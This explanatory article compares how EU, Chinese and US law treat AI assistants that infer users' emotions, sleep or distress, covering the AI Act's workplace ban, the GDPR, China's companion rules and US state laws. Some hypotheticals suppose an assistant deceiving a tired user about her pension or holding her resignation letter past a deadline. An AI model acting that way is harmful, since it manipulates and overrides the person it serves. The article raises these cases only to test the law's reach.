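The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an employer cannot use either exception for a program that watches for burnout. The guidelines limit the medical exception to uses such as therapy with approved medical devices, and they rule out general monitoring of stress or well-being. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses workplace devices that read heart rate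 variability and skin responses, so these limits also matter for ordinary wearables.

The ban has no exception for workers who agree. If the woman asked her employer's assistant to watch her pulse for signs of anger and warn her before she sent a letter, the ban could still prevent the company from offering this. That protects workers who would feel unable to refuse, but it also denies some of them a feature they might want. It is less clear whether the ban applies if she uses her own ring and private assistant at her desk. Freshfields reports that "workplace" covers any setting in which someone works, but the case for the ban is weaker when the employer neither chose the tool nor sees its results.

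The Commission also applies the ban to inferring intentions, according to Freshfields. An employer therefore couldn't use biometric data to predict who is about to resign, even if the system never labeled anyone as unhappy. The Act also lets member states adopt or keep laws that protect workers better.

### Notice now, stricter duties later

Outside work and education, the AI Act allows emotion recognition, but Article 50 requires *deployers*, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, to inform the people exposed to it. Stephenson Harwood reports that they must do so by the time of first exposure. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and the law firm Cobalt confirms that the July amendment didn't postpone it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes an exception for some systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes.

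A person who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, so the duty to inform doesn't fall on the woman. It most likely falls on the company that runs the assistant, though the Act fits more easily when one organization buys a system and uses it on other people. One general notice at the start may be enough to comply, but it is probably the weakest form of disclosure.

The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(3) And 50(4) Transparency Obligations* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The accuracy requirement could be hard to meet for a stress score that barely tracks how stressed people feel. But the July amendment delayed these duties for stand-alone systems from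 August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Until the duties apply, a company can offer a mood-reading assistant to private users without meeting them.

Two other bans already apply to private use, but both are narrow. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Suppose the assistant waits for a morning when the woman is likely to give in and then misleads her about her pension. This technique may qualify, but a regulator would also have to show that staying in the job was likely to harm her significantly.

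The second ban covers exploiting a person's vulnerability, but only if the vulnerability comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One short night of sleep isn't on that list, so a company that offers a $40 sleep course on the mornings when people are most tired would probably fall outside the ban, unless it also exploited something such as a customer's debts or long-term depression.

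### What data protection law adds

EU data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, and it covers inferences that fall outside the Act's definition. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about someone's physical or mental health gets special protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it in a consumer product. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data from which someone can deduce sensitive facts. "Slept four hours" may therefore count as health data when an assistant uses it to judge a person's condition. "Probably depressed" almost certainly counts, even if the assistant inferred it from an email.

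Consent must also be specific, so permission to answer questions about the woman's sleep wouldn't automatically cover judging her letters. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse. The AI Act's ban doesn't cover an employer that wants to detect fatigue from a ring, but the employer may struggle to justify doing so under the GDPR.

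The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A ten-minute delay would hardly qualify, but holding a resignation past the notice deadline might. A company would have a stronger legal position if the user had explicitly asked for such delays, though she would still have the right to contest the decision and have a human review it.

### China's rule for companions

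In December 2025, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft regulation on human-like AI services. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) would have required providers to be able to recognize users' states, to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, the provider would have had to hand the conversation over to a human and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

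The government issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation, shows that the general duty to assess emotions is gone, as is the human takeover. Providers must instead identify safety risks promptly and respond in proportion:

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence | Remind the user, for example in a pop-up, that an AI is producing the replies |
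| Extreme emotions | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
| Serious financial loss, or clear signs of a threat to life such as self-harm | Intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

Most of these duties begin when the provider finds a problem, but two other provisions make it difficult for companies to avoid looking. Providers must have safeguards for mental health and warnings about dependence, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme states. They must submit an assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. So Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) is broadly right that the rules require platforms to detect emotional distress, though the final text no longer requires them to assess everyone's ordinary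 moods.

The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. The draft lacked the word "sustained", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treated the draft's scope as an open question. The final version exempts work assistants, customer service and education tools only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A product labelled a work assistant would therefore still be covered if it comforted its users every evening.

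China's rules bar providers from making it a goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this one doesn't require significant harm, but the penalties are far smaller. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives a top fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health, though authorities can also order a company to stop the service. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

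### The United States: who offers it and what they claim

The United States has no general federal ban on inferring emotions. The rules depend on the state, the kind of service and what its maker claims about it.

Illinois has one of the most direct restrictions. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. It also bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law protects human clinical judgment, but its clause on emotions doesn't cover general assistants. Under the Act, an assistant may infer that a user is sad without a clinician checking the inference, provided that its maker doesn't offer it as therapy.

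New York and California instead require some detection. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol that includes such referrals. Both laws cover what users express, so neither requires a company to infer despair from a user's pulse. Both laws exclude many business tools.

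New York's definition of a companion includes remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that checks on its user's mood after every bad night would do all three, which would move it closer to that definition.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects consumer health data, including health information inferred from other data. Companies must get consent to collect this data unless they need it to provide something the consumer has requested. The law doesn't protect people acting as employees. They have some protection under the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, which generally allows employers to ask workers medical questions only when the questions are job-related and necessary for the business. An assistant that reports workers' sleep to a manager could fall under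 that rule, though the rule is looser for voluntary wellness programs.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at a maker's claims and the risk to users. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, it doesn't intend to regulate low-risk products as medical devices if they only promote a healthy lifestyle, for example by helping users manage sleep or stress. A product that claims to diagnose or treat insomnia or depression falls outside this policy. "You slept four hours, so consider an early night" is wellness advice, while "Your sleep pattern indicates depression" is closer to a diagnosis, even if both come from the same smart ring. A maker can therefore avoid medical device regulation by claiming less, and its users may then rely on an inference that no regulator has examined.

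### One assistant in three systems

Suppose the woman's assistant detects poor sleep and low mood, first in a work account her employer provides and then in her private account. The work case is hypothetical for ChatGPT's health feature because OpenAI offers it only on personal plans.

| Account and inference | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work: poor sleep, from the ring | Outside the emotion ban; GDPR makes it hard to justify | Outside the companion rules; privacy law applies | No general ban; limits on employers' medical inquiries may apply |
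| Work: low mood, from the ring | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses | As above | As above |
| Work: low mood, from typed words | Outside the ban on the Commission's reading; GDPR applies | As above | As above |
| Private: poor sleep, from the ring | Allowed, usually with explicit consent | Allowed, with separate consent for sensitive data | Allowed; some states require consent |
| Private: low mood | Allowed with a legal basis; notice required if inferred from the ring | Allowed with consent; a companion must respond if distress becomes extreme | Allowed; companions in some states must respond to suicidal statements |

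Moving from the private account to the work account changes the answer most in Europe, where the employer's power is a main reason for the ban. In China, it matters more whether the assistant acts as a companion. If it only drafts and sends letters, the new rules don't require it to notice that she is miserable. If it has comforted her for months, it must respond to extreme distress, but a bad mood and four hours of sleep don't qualify as that.

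Even when an assistant detects a user's state legally, the law still limits what it may do next. It could lawfully learn in all three places that she slept badly and still break the law by deceiving her about her pension. An assistant that asks "Do you want to send this now?" before every resignation infers nothing, so it is unlikely to break any of these rules.

### Why some rules forbid what others demand

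Some lawmakers restrict emotion inference because they worry that powerful institutions will act on wrong inferences, while others require it because they worry that a company will see a user in distress and let the chatbot carry on as usual. The second concern has a basis in real cases. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on American policy, describes suicides among underage users and the lawsuits that followed. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

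Much of the conflict is only apparent, because the rules deal with different evidence and different people. "I want to kill myself" needs far less interpretation than a fast pulse, and a chatbot that offers a crisis line has less power over the user than an employer who decides on promotions. Under the Commission's reading, the EU's ban does not cover typed text, which is useful here because a company's assistant can recognize and respond to a worker's suicidal message. If lawmakers extended the ban to text, they would need to make sure that the safety exception covered this use.

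A system can't find the few people in danger without examining everyone else's messages. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector for acute distress, about 11 in 12 alerts were false. Offering all 12 people a phone number does little harm, but contacting their families could reveal private troubles and teach users to hide what they feel. China's final rules ease only part of this problem. They dropped the draft's duty to assess ordinary emotions but kept the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. They also extended that duty to serious financial loss, which the draft had covered only for elderly users.

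Rules meant to protect vulnerable users could again push providers to infer more about them. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the Chinese rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose taking mental condition into account. They have a point, because a lonely 40-year-old with severe depression may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old. But a provider would have to ask or infer who has depression, and a list of its most vulnerable users would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. A safer rule would let users declare a condition and forbid the provider to use crisis signals for advertising, training or deciding which letters to delay.
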